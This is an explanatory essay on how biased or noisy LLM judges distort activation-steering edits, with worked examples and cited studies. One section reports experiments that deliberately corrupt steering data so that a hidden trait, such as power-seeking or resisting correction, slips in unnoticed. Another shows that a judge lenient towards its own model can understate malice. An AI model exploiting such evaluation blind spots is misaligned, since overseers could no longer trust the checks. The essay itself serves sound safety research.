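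No label was wrong here. Success and failure simply coincided with which answer was correct, so the direction captured the answer instead of the reasoning. Applying it only at the final answer had the full effect, while applying it only during the reasoning had none. (The results on edit strength are less clear. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength repaired the failures without damaging the rest, but their own table lists perfect overall accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and a collapse only at 1.5.)

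They also shuffled the success and failure labels and got a direction that still flipped the model's answers. By the formula for random errors, shuffling should leave almost no direction. It still had an effect probably because they rescaled each direction to a fixed length, which enlarges whatever remains by chance, and because the remainder in these activations lay mostly along the difference between the two answers. Rescaling can therefore make a meaningless direction look strong, although it also corrects a direction that is too short.

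### Corrupting the data on purpose

Anderson and colleagues measured how much bad data it takes to disrupt steering. They used three open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, and six behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive and resisting correction. Each behaviour had 1,000 pairs of answers, 800 for computing the direction and 200 for testing it. The main score was how much the model favoured the answer showing the behaviour, so most of the results don't depend on a judge.

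They corrupted a growing share of the training pairs, up to 40%, in three ways. Random corruption replaced pairs with strings of random characters. Mislabelling swapped the two answers in a pair. Coordinated corruption replaced pairs with those for one of the other behaviours, which has its own direction *v*′.

The formulas above give a rough estimate of the effect when a share *p* of the pairs is bad. Random text adds the same thing to both averages and leaves (1 − *p*)*v*. Swapping leaves (1 − 2*p*)*v*, and coordinated corruption gives (1 − *p*)*v* + *pv*′. The table applies these formulas to *p* = 30%, assuming that *v* and *v*′ are equally long. "Length kept" is measured along the original direction, and the last column shows the researchers' results.

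| Corruption | Length kept, by formula | Tilt, by formula | Effect on steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 70% | 0° | Little loss, even at 40% |
| Swapped answers | 40% | 0° | Clear loss beyond about 20% |
| Pairs for an opposed behaviour (cosine −0.67) | 50% | 24° | Intended behaviour weakens and the other usually grows |
| Pairs for a similar behaviour (cosine 0.80) | 94% | 11° | Small, inconsistent change in the intended behaviour, but a clear bias towards the other |

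The measured directions are consistent with this. Random text and swapped answers hardly changed the direction's angle but shortened it, and swapped answers shortened it much more. Coordinated corruption changed both the angle and the length. In a few cases with the two larger models, the other behaviour didn't grow as expected.

Overall, steering kept working until 10 to 20% of the data was bad. This doesn't show that a judge with 80 or 90% accuracy is safe. The researchers tuned the edit strength on clean data and then kept it fixed, so they counted a shorter direction as a failure even though retuning might have repaired it. More importantly, the tolerance applies only to the intended behaviour. In a separate test, they rotated directions by adding outliers to the activations. Performance declined gradually as the angle increased, but varied widely between runs. A direction tilted by 30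 degrees still has 87% of its length along the intended one, so it can pass a test of the intended behaviour while pushing the model towards something nobody tested. Anderson and colleagues make the same point about deliberate attacks, where an inserted trait may go unnoticed because the main one still responds.

Scores on a 100-question test of general knowledge barely moved, so they didn't reveal the harm either. Using 8,068 training pairs instead of 800 made the results vary less between runs, but corruption did about as much harm.

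### Why a robust average is only a partial cure

A robust average is one that a minority of bad data can't move far. The one that worked best for Anderson and colleagues comes from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, describe a practical version:

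1. Use half of the data to estimate a rough centre.
2. Measure how far every point lies from that centre, and drop the farthest ones, as many as the number of bad points you expect.
3. Average the distances and directions of the remaining points from the centre, and adjust the centre accordingly.

The researcher does this for each labelled group and subtracts one result from the other. With up to 30% random text, the resulting edit worked as well as one from clean data. The method also recovered most of the loss from swapped answers, mainly by restoring length, and most of the damage from opposed behaviours. It had almost no effect on clean data, so there is little harm in trying it.

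The robust method was least reliable when the two behaviours were similar. When the researchers mixed power-seeking pairs into wealth-seeking data, its direction in one case ended up closer to power-seeking than the plain average was, because the method discarded wealth-seeking pairs and kept power-seeking ones. Several other robust methods did worse. They often gave nearly the same direction as the corrupted average, and some found no outliers.

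Distance from the centre is a poor way to spot bad points in data with thousands of dimensions. In a standard bell-shaped cloud with 4,096 dimensions, a typical point lies about 64 units from the centre (the square root of 4,096). A cluster of bad points can lie 64 units away too, so no single point stands out. Yet if the cluster makes up 10% of the data, it can move the average by about 6.4 units. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) notes that some error remains even with infinite data when an adversary controls a fixed share of it.

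I infer that a biased judge most resembles coordinated corruption with a similar behaviour, which the robust average handles worst. The judge's mistakes share a theme, such as tone, which the judge confuses with the target behaviour because the two usually occur together. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes a judge that counted related concepts as the one it was supposed to detect. These false detections fell substantially once its instructions listed related concepts that should not count. The comparison with coordinated corruption isn't exact, because Anderson and colleagues inserted whole pairs from another dataset, whereas a judge mislabels individual answers. A direct test would repeat their experiment with a real judge's mistakes.

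A blind spot also removes good data. In the business-plan example, the "flattering" group contains only gushing comments, so they aren't outliers in it. Sober flattery is missing from the group, and no method of discarding comments can restore it. Anderson and Phillips found that this kind of corruption, where good points go missing, causes a consistent error that is hard to avoid with any of the methods they compared.

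### Errors at a cutoff

Steering with a slightly wrong direction makes the edit slightly wrong. A small error can matter more when a researcher selects components, because each one is either included or left out entirely. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* picks latents by how much their average activation differs between the two labelled groups, much as the researcher in the business-plan example picked neurons.

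Suppose one place is left on the list of 20 neurons. Flattery raises neuron A's activation by 0.50, and enthusiasm doesn't affect it. Flattery raises neuron B's activation by only 0.10, but enthusiasm raises it by 0.90. With the weights from the earlier example, A scores 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.35, and B scores 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.43. So the researcher edits B at full strength and leaves A alone, although A responds five times as strongly to flattery.

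Random errors matter more here too. They shrink all the scores in proportion, so the ranking would stay the same with unlimited data, but in a real sample the scores near the cutoff are often so close that a single label can decide which neuron is selected. For example, the 20th neuron might score 0.412 and the 21st 0.408. If one of the 300 comments marked as flattering has an activation 2 units above the group's average for the 20th neuron and an ordinary one for the 21st, removing that comment lowers the 20th neuron's average by about 0.007, and it drops off the list. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, warn that selection can turn small fluctuations in scores into large differences in the chosen components. The change matters less when the swapped neurons do nearly the same thing.

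Selecting a few latents doesn't seem to protect against label errors. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this by randomly flipping up to half of the training labels in 113 classification tasks. At every error rate, probes built on 128 selected latents did no better on average than ordinary logistic regression on the activations. The researchers also didn't use held-out scores to choose the better method for each task, because the held-out labels were corrupted too. The same problem can arise when someone decides how many neurons to edit by checking how well those neurons predict the judge's labels.

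As with the Obama-era headlines, a latent that tracks an irrelevant feature can be on the list even when every label is correct. In a task that separated human writing from ChatGPT's, one of the top latents responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts were more likely to end in a space.

### Editing, relabelling and editing again

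If flattery remains after an edit, the obvious next step is to edit again using the judge's labels for new comments. No published experiment seems to have tested this loop, so the following is an inference from the formulas above.

Suppose each round of editing pushes the model 0.4 units in an unintended direction. If chance causes the push, its direction varies from round to round and the pushes partly cancel, so the total after four rounds is typically about 0.8 units (0.4 × √4). If the judge's response to tone causes it, all four pushes point the same way and add up to 1.6 units.

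Each edit also changes the comments that the judge labels next. After the first edit in the business-plan example, the judge marked 50 comments out of 1,000, and two outcomes were possible. If flattery had really fallen, 100 of the 950 comments it passed were flattering, and a direction computed from the new labels would lean 44 degrees towards tone, about the same as before. If the assistant had only become calmer, 350 of the 950 were flattering. The two groups then differ less in flattery, and the lean grows to 53 degrees. (Both figures assume that 140 honest comments are still enthusiastic.)

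So the second edit is less accurately targeted in the case where the first one failed. If it toned down the last 50 gushing comments, the judge would label none of the 1,000 comments as flattering, and the researcher would probably stop there, even though 400 were still flattering.

### Keeping only the confident labels

A common way to handle label errors is to discard the examples the judge is unsure about, and this often works. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) examined cases where language models disagreed with paid human annotators, and found that the models were right more often when they were more confident. If a judge's mistakes are mostly on examples it is unsure about, discarding those examples removes many of the mistakes.

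Keeping only the labels a judge is confident about works badly when the judge is confidently wrong. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanied the right answer. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays, where a classifier can learn to look for the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. The classifier then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who may still be waiting for treatment.

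Keeping only confident predictions raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but accuracy rose much less, or fell, for the group in which the cue misled the classifier. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities and the cue was gender, the worst group's accuracy fell as the researchers raised the confidence threshold. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, keeping the most confident half of predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

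Discarding cases can cause bias even if the remaining labels are correct. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) is about models that infer people's demographic group from their names. It explains that estimates from the remaining cases are biased whenever a model's refusals are related to the outcome under study.

Methods for cleaning labels have a related weakness. Confident learning, which *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) reviews, estimates how often each class is mislabelled and removes the most doubtful examples. It assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, which is false when the judge responds to tone. Errors that do fit the assumption shorten a difference of means without changing its direction, so they are the ones the researcher least needs to remove.

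In the business-plan example, the judge's confidence would probably be lowest for the 140 honest comments that sound enthusiastic. Dropping them leaves 560 comments in the "honest" group, all calm and 100 of them flattering. This increases the lean towards tone from 43 degrees to 51.

Those 140 comments were also the most useful ones in the sample. They are honest but have the same enthusiastic tone as the 300 marked comments, which are flattering, so comparing only these two sets gives a direction that doesn't include tone. The researcher can make that comparison only if they suspect that tone is the problem and have kept the comments.

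## How accurate are evaluator models, and where do their errors gather?

Researchers who use a judge in steering work often test it by asking people to score some of the same outputs. Reported agreement ranges from moderate to very high, but the samples are small.

Several projects reuse the judge from AxBench, a public benchmark for steering methods. GPT-4o-mini gives each steered answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the intended concept, another for addressing the instruction and a third for fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this judge to compare 23 methods and recounts how its scores were checked against people's. Five people each scored 30 steered answers from Gemma-2-9B. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, about as closely as their scores correlated with each other (0.57).

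The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. This reasonably supports using it in place of one person, but it is weaker support for using it thousands of times, because a judge's bias doesn't average out. A correlation of 0.58 is also modest, since one set of scores accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other (0.58² ≈ 0.34).

Other steering studies report closer agreement. They include Jafari, Xue and Salim's *MetaSteer* (2026), *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

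| Study | Outputs checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench judge | 30 per person | Correlation 0.58 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 50 | Intraclass correlation about 0.70 |
| Gao and colleagues | 102 | Accuracy 94% |
| Feng and colleagues | 200 | Correlation 0.91 |
| *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* | 432 | Correlation 0.87 |
| Fan and colleagues | 600 | Kappa 0.83 |

These figures are hard to compare. An ordinary correlation ignores a constant difference, so a judge that scored every answer one point too high could still have a correlation of 1. Intraclass correlation usually counts that difference as disagreement. Jafari et al. and Gao et al. each relied on a single human annotator, so their figures also depend on that person's habits.

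Fan and colleagues had GPT-5-nano label 1.42 million steered answers as steered too little, successfully or too much. This is by far the largest set of labels in the table, and it also had the largest check. GPT-5-nano's kappa was 0.83 with people but 0.74 with GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. Checking it only against GPT-5.5 would therefore have made it look less accurate than checking it against people.

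### An answer to the charge of circularity

Feng and colleagues tested whether one model's scores are reliable evidence about a steered model. They computed directions for ten personality traits, such as "outgoing" and "careless", and scored the steered answers with GPT-4.1-mini, then again with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every trait and edit strength, the three average scores were within 3.4 points of each other on a 100-point scale. Three human experts also rated 200 answers without knowing the edit strength. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with GPT's and with Claude's. The mean score was 3.28 out of 5 for each of these two models and 3.29 for the experts.

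This correlation is good evidence that the steering had a real effect on the answers, but weaker evidence that the judge can tell similar edits apart. The 200 answers came from four edit strengths, ranging from suppressing a trait to doubling the push towards it. In the main experiment, the average score for "careless" rose from 0.7 at the lowest strength to 96.2 at the highest. Most attentive readers would put answers that different in the right order, and such a wide spread raises the correlation.

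In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), 15 people and a Qwen judge rated the analogies in 90 answers. The rank correlation between the human and judge ratings was 0.81 for answers from a Qwen model, 0.60 for Gemma and 0.50 for Llama. The paper attributes the low figure for Llama to weak steering, which left the answers too similar to rank reliably. Agreement may also have been highest for the Qwen model because the judge comes from the same family, and three models are too few to separate the two explanations. Researchers choosing between neighbouring edit strengths usually compare similar answers, so the lower correlations may be more relevant to them.

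The experts also used the judge's scoring instructions, so the comparison is a fair test of whether the judge applies them correctly, but not of whether the instructions are any good. If they listed enthusiasm as a sign of flattery, experts who followed them would make the same mistake as the judge.

A judge model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still misstate how much an edit did. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steered a Qwen model to write requests more like a human user's. Thirty people rated 200 requests, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the judge's. From no steering to the strongest steering, the average human rating rose by 1.54 points and the judge's by 1.76, so the judge overstated the effect by about 14%.

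The error can also differ between methods, so a bias measured on one doesn't necessarily apply to another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compared five methods on 296 answers rated by 23 people. The judge model and the people ranked the methods in the same order, and both gave the best one 1.01 out of 2, but their scores for the second-best differed (0.50 and 0.66).

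### The same judge before and after an edit

Agreement depends on which outputs people check. In the business-plan example, the judge caught 300 of the 400 flattering comments and raised no false alarms. Anyone who tested it at that point would have found it accurate on 900 of 1,000 comments. Applying it to the two possible outcomes of the edit gives these figures:

| Comments being judged | Accuracy | Kappa |
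|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 90% | 0.78 |
| After: less flattery | 90% | 0.46 |
| After: only a calmer tone | 65% | 0.15 |

The judge is the same in every row, but the edit changed the mix of comments it assessed. Testing the judge on the original assistant's comments would not have shown the fall in agreement.

The studies in the first table did check steered outputs, which avoids the worst of the problem. But they mostly pooled answers across concepts, methods or edit strengths, while a researcher normally adopts one edit. Any unusual outputs from that edit would make up only a small part of the pooled sample.

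The way a researcher draws the sample also affects the measured accuracy. Gao and colleagues chose theirs so that each of the judge's labels was represented, which helps show how often a given label is right but can hide missed cases. In the outcome with less flattery, for example, the judge marked 50 comments and passed 950, of which 100 were flattering. If a person checks all 50 marked comments and a random 50 of the others, all the marked ones will be correct and about five of the others will be wrong. The measured accuracy will be about 95%, even though the judge missed 100 of the 150 flattering comments.

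Rare failures are even harder to detect. If an edit causes a dangerous answer once in 100 outputs, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none. A judge that missed all of these answers would still be 99% accurate if it made no other mistakes.

### Vague categories and unexpected failures

Judges are most accurate when the question has a definite answer. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) validated several judges with 400 human annotations. The judge that marked answers to benchmark questions reached a kappa of 0.88, but the judges that assessed a set of categories for types of reasoning reached only 0.45 to 0.52, and most disagreements were in ambiguous categories. Similarly, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* found a correlation of 0.95 for narrowly defined concepts and 0.83 for the broadest ones.

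In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), people reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.6's labels for 100 steered outputs. They agreed with 99% of its sentiment labels, 89% of its formality labels and 73% of its fluency labels. When the formality label was "informal", they agreed only 55% of the time. The reviewers could see Claude's label when deciding whether they agreed, which tends to raise agreement, so 55% is especially poor.

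People also find some of these properties hard to judge. In the study of simulated users, the judge's informality ratings had a correlation of only 0.44 with people's, but people also agreed with one another least on informality. Low agreement can therefore mean that the instructions are vague, which replacing the judge won't fix. Judging flattery is more like judging informality than marking arithmetic.

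Evaluator models may be least accurate on failures that nobody planned for. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) switched off attention heads and had a judge model label each changed answer as incoherent, a failure to retrieve information, or "other". One of the researchers independently labelled 50 of these answers and agreed with the judge on 39. They agreed on 37 of the 40 answers that both placed in one of the two named categories, but on only two of the ten that at least one of them labelled "other". Ten cases are very few, but an edit's unexpected side effects are likely to end up in this kind of category.

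### When the format changes the verdict

A judge model can give different verdicts on the same text when the format of the question changes. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. A researcher who counted 3 and above as similar would get opposite labels from the two questions.

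To find the cause, they traced which connections inside five open models affected the verdict. They took pairs of prompts that should receive different ratings, ran each model on one prompt, and replaced the connections' values with those from the other, starting with the most important connections. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, replacing the values of 200 or fewer connections reproduced nearly all of the difference in rating.

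Feldhus and colleagues then compared the connections used for ratings with those used for yes-or-no answers. The two shared components in the middle and later layers, then split into separate branches near the output. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed in Gemma-3-12B, three were used for both formats, nine only for ratings and five only for yes-or-no answers. They conclude that the shared part computes a fairly stable judgment and that the branches distort it when they turn it into an answer. If so, the model's underlying judgment may be better than its answers, and researchers could read it from the activations.

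The wording of a judge's instructions has a similar effect. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) had a judge compare a corrected steering method with a simpler one on 50 items, using three versions of the instructions. The judge picked the corrected method on 20, 24 and 33 items, so the wording determined which method won. Between any two versions, the judge's verdicts matched on only 46 to 60% of items.

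Judges can also detect the same defect but rate its severity differently. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, inserted errors into summaries and had two specialised judges rate the summaries from 1 to 5. For most kinds of error other than swapped names and reversed meanings, Themis usually gave a 3 and Prometheus a 4. With a pass mark of 4, Prometheus would accept most of these summaries and Themis would reject them.

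Some older biases matter for editing because edits often change style. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour longer answers and answers in certain positions, and that they overlook faulty reasoning when the conclusion is right. An edit that makes answers longer could therefore score higher without improving the answers in any other way.

### Preference for familiar writing

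The same review lists judges' preference for their own outputs. This preference can extend to the outputs of related models. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,245 job profiles in which judges favoured applications written by a model from their own family regardless of quality, with a bias of 67 to 82% depending on the model.

A judge that often prefers its own answer isn't necessarily biased, because its answer may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two cases by using questions with known answers:

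bias = (share of its answers that are worse) × (how often it prefers those) − (share that are better) × (how often it rejects those)

Suppose a judge compares its answers with another model's on 100 questions, and its own are better on 60. If it chooses its own answer on 57 of those 60 and on 20 of the other 40, it wrongly chooses its own answer 20 times and wrongly rejects it 3 times, so the bias is 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. If it made ten errors of each kind, the bias would be zero despite 20 wrong verdicts. The paper therefore concentrates on the first term, the share of questions on which the judge wrongly chooses its own answer.

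Using a different model as the judge helps only if it is different enough. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had nine judges score 39 models on difficult questions. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself. In some editing studies, the judge is the same model as the one being edited. Wang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o to grade steered answers from GPT-4o. A judge that is lenient towards its own style could make the steered model seem less malicious than it is.

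Researchers have tried to remove a judge's preference for its own answers by editing the judge. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) built steering vectors from examples of justified and unjustified self-preference. Steering prevented the unjustified kind in up to 97% of cases, but it made the judge unstable when its self-preference was justified. One plausible explanation is that the vectors mainly captured whether the judge chose its own answer, and only partly whether that choice was justified.

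### Errors that judges share

People usually correct for one judge model's quirks by adding a second judge. This works to the extent that the two make different mistakes, but several studies have found that judge models often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

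Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges by treating their answers as the answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong. Both errors can occur without the judge favouring a particular style.

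Voting doesn't remove shared errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim:

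both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each judge accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. With one kind of probe, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 within model families, which raises the figure to 4.2%. The correlation across families was 0.26, which gives 3.3%. Halving both error rates to 5% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower the figure more, to 2.0%.

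Their measurements on 15 open models are consistent with this. With that probe, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the figures were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. In the models' written answers, as many as 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. They also cite Kohli's estimate that a panel of nine leading judges provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

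Agreement between judges can therefore make them look more accurate than they are. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small judges whose scores correlated at 0.28 and 0.34 with people's ratings, but at 0.53 with each other. Both gave scores that were too high. Without the human ratings, the agreement among Feng and colleagues' three judges is therefore limited evidence of their accuracy.

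### How a biased classifier changed the models it guided

In an older case, such an error passed into edited models. Toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless text as toxic when it is written in African American English or mentions minority groups. Xu and colleagues examined the consequences in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They made GPT-2 less toxic using several methods, including one that uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations as it generates text.

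The detoxified models became worse at handling African American English and text that mentioned minority groups, and stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Xu and colleagues traced the problem to accidental associations in the toxicity data, which the detoxification methods had exploited. The classifier's toxicity score alone would have shown an improvement.

Today's judges are far more capable than those classifiers, but the 55% agreement on "informal" in *Steering Without Breaking* is a reason for caution. A judge can also confuse informality with dialect. Before using a judge to edit a model's tone, a researcher could give the judge the same harmless messages in several dialects and see whether its verdicts change.

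## What happens when many edits are tried and the evaluator's favourite is kept?

Researchers usually try edits to many components at several strengths, have the judge score each version, and keep the one with the highest score. That score usually overstates how good the version is, partly because of luck in which outputs were sampled and sometimes also because the judge misses certain flaws. Having the same judge score new outputs corrects for the luck but not for the missed flaws.

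### A hundred latents that do nothing

Suppose the business-plan assistant flatters in 30% of its comments, and a researcher suspects 100 SAE latents that in fact have nothing to do with flattery. The researcher turns down one latent at a time, collects 50 new comments for each and has a judge label them. To isolate the effect of luck, assume the judge never makes a mistake.

Each latent should leave about 15 flattering comments out of 50, but the count varies by chance. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is

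√(50 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 3.2 comments, or 6.5 percentage points

A latent that has no effect on flattery has less than a 1% chance of leaving seven or fewer flattering comments. Among 100 such latents, the chance that at least one does so is about 52%. The best one will therefore typically appear to cut flattery from 30% to 14%.

The size of this illusion depends on how many latents the researcher tries and how many comments each one gets:

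| Useless latents tried | Apparent cut by the best, 50 comments each | Apparent cut by the best, 500 comments each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 16 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 20 points | 6 points |

With 50 answers per latent, the best of 100 useless latents would typically seem to change the behaviour by only about 18 points, even at a base rate of 50%, where counts vary most. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the 53% effect that OpenAI's researchers found among their 100 latents, unless they sampled far fewer answers.

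The remedy is to test the winner again on new comments. With 1,000 of them, the useless latent will leave about 300 flattering ones, give or take 30, so the apparent effect disappears.

### Double dipping, and how fresh data goes stale

Skipping this retest is a case of double dipping, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned neuroscientists about in a well-known 2009 paper. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example with real neurons. Researchers apply a treatment and find no overall change in how fast the neurons fire. They then divide the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet ones sped up. But some of those neurons were quiet only by chance when first measured, and would have sped up without the treatment.

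Selecting on one measure can also change the answer to a different question. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of how people recall events from their own lives, looked for connections across the whole brain instead of only among the most active regions. Several of the most active regions were not in the networks it found. The researchers write that the results would have been "strikingly different" if they had kept only active regions.

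Double dipping often happens gradually. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between preliminary plots and preliminary tests for months, until they lose track of which came first. Someone developing an edit can easily do the same. They read a few outputs, adjust the strength, ask the judge for another score and drop a neuron that seems to cause trouble, until they lose count of how many versions they rejected before the final one.

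Reusing the retest data can also make the retest unreliable. Adaptive data analysis is the branch of statistics that studies analyses whose later steps depend on earlier results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) points out that researchers often test many predictors on the same held-out data and report only the best. Suppose the winning latent fails on the plans from the 1,000 new comments, so the researcher tries the runner-up on those plans, and then the third. The researcher is now using the plans to choose a latent as well as to test it. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends that researchers explore freely on one set of data and confirm their findings on another before publishing. Fresh data is easier to get for edits than for brain scans, because a model can comment on another 1,000 plans in minutes.

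However, the same judge still scores the new plans. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a broader kind of circularity that is closer to this problem. Researchers present a known result as a new discovery because they never compare it with a benchmark that includes existing knowledge. Rubinov estimates that this has affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade. New recordings wouldn't help if researchers repeated the same inadequate comparison.

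### When a retest confirms the wrong thing

To add the blind spot, write the effect that the judge reports as a sum:

judged effect = true effect + blind-spot effect + noise

All three are in percentage points, and a positive number means less flattery. The blind-spot effect is the part that improves the judge's rating without reducing flattery, for example by making the assistant calmer. The noise is random variation from sampling.

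Suppose that across the candidate edits, the three parts of the judged effect are independent, average zero and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with standard deviations of 3, 4 and 5 points. Their variances, the squares of these numbers, add up to 50, so the standard deviation of the judged effect is √50, or about 7.1 points. The researcher keeps an edit with a judged gain of 20 points, roughly what the best of 250 candidates would score.

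On average, each part contributes to that score in proportion to its variance:

| Part of the judged gain | Variance | Expected contribution to the 20 points | Remains when the same judge retests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 9 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Blind-spot effect | 16 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Noise | 25 | 10.0 | No |

A large retest by the same judge would show a gain of about 10 points, but 6.4 of those points would come from the blind spot, because the retest removes only the noise. The result would still look like confirmation, especially to a careful researcher who expected the score to fall because the winner had probably been lucky. The score would have fallen as expected, and the remaining gain would be substantial, with a narrow margin of error.

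The retest hasn't changed the best estimate of the true gain either. The estimate was 20 × 9/50 = 3.6 before the retest and is 10 × 9/25 = 3.6 after it. Even if the retest were large enough to remove all noise, there would still be about a 7% chance that the edit had made flattery more common. The retest was worth doing because a result near zero, instead of the 10 that the statistical model predicted, would have shown that the edit's apparent gain was mostly luck.

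Better measurement during the search helps. If the researcher had collected enough comments for each candidate to eliminate the noise, the best of 250 would have an expected true gain of about 5.1 points. If the judge also had no blind spot, the expected gain would be about 8.5 points.

The assumption that blind-spot effects average zero is optimistic when the candidates come from the same judge's labels, because these candidates tend to lean towards whatever the judge confuses with flattery. Suppose their blind-spot effects average 5 points instead, and everything else stays the same. An edit with a judged gain of 20 would then show a higher gain on the retest than before, 12.5 points, but its expected true gain would fall to 2.7. Useful labels should also improve the candidates' true effects on average. If those averaged 5 points too, the retest would show 15 points, of which 6.8 would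 be real.

### When further search makes things worse

In this example, a higher judged gain always means a higher expected true gain, even if the difference is small. Choosing the favourite from more edits therefore wastes effort but does no harm. Experiments with reward models, which score answers and guide a language model's training, show that stronger selection can also do harm.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the score being optimised with the score it was meant to approximate. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, then used these to improve a language model's answers. One method was to generate *n* answers and keep the one the small model scored highest. The other was reinforcement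 learning, which adjusts the language model's weights to earn higher scores. As they optimised harder, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

For the first method, the large model's score followed a simple curve:

true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

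Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. It is the square root of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it grows very slowly with *n*, the number of answers. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 60,000 answers lowers it to about 1.16. The researchers chose the form of the curve using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it also fitted when they extended the searches to 60,000.

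Gao and colleagues derive the same proportional formula as the example above, and note that it can't explain the fall. They think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the small reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model will keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. Editing carries a similar risk, because a strong edit can produce outputs unlike any that people have checked the judge on.

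Later studies found the same problem in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. But the study used GPT-4's preferences as its stand-in for the truth, so it couldn't detect any blind spots in GPT-4's judgment.

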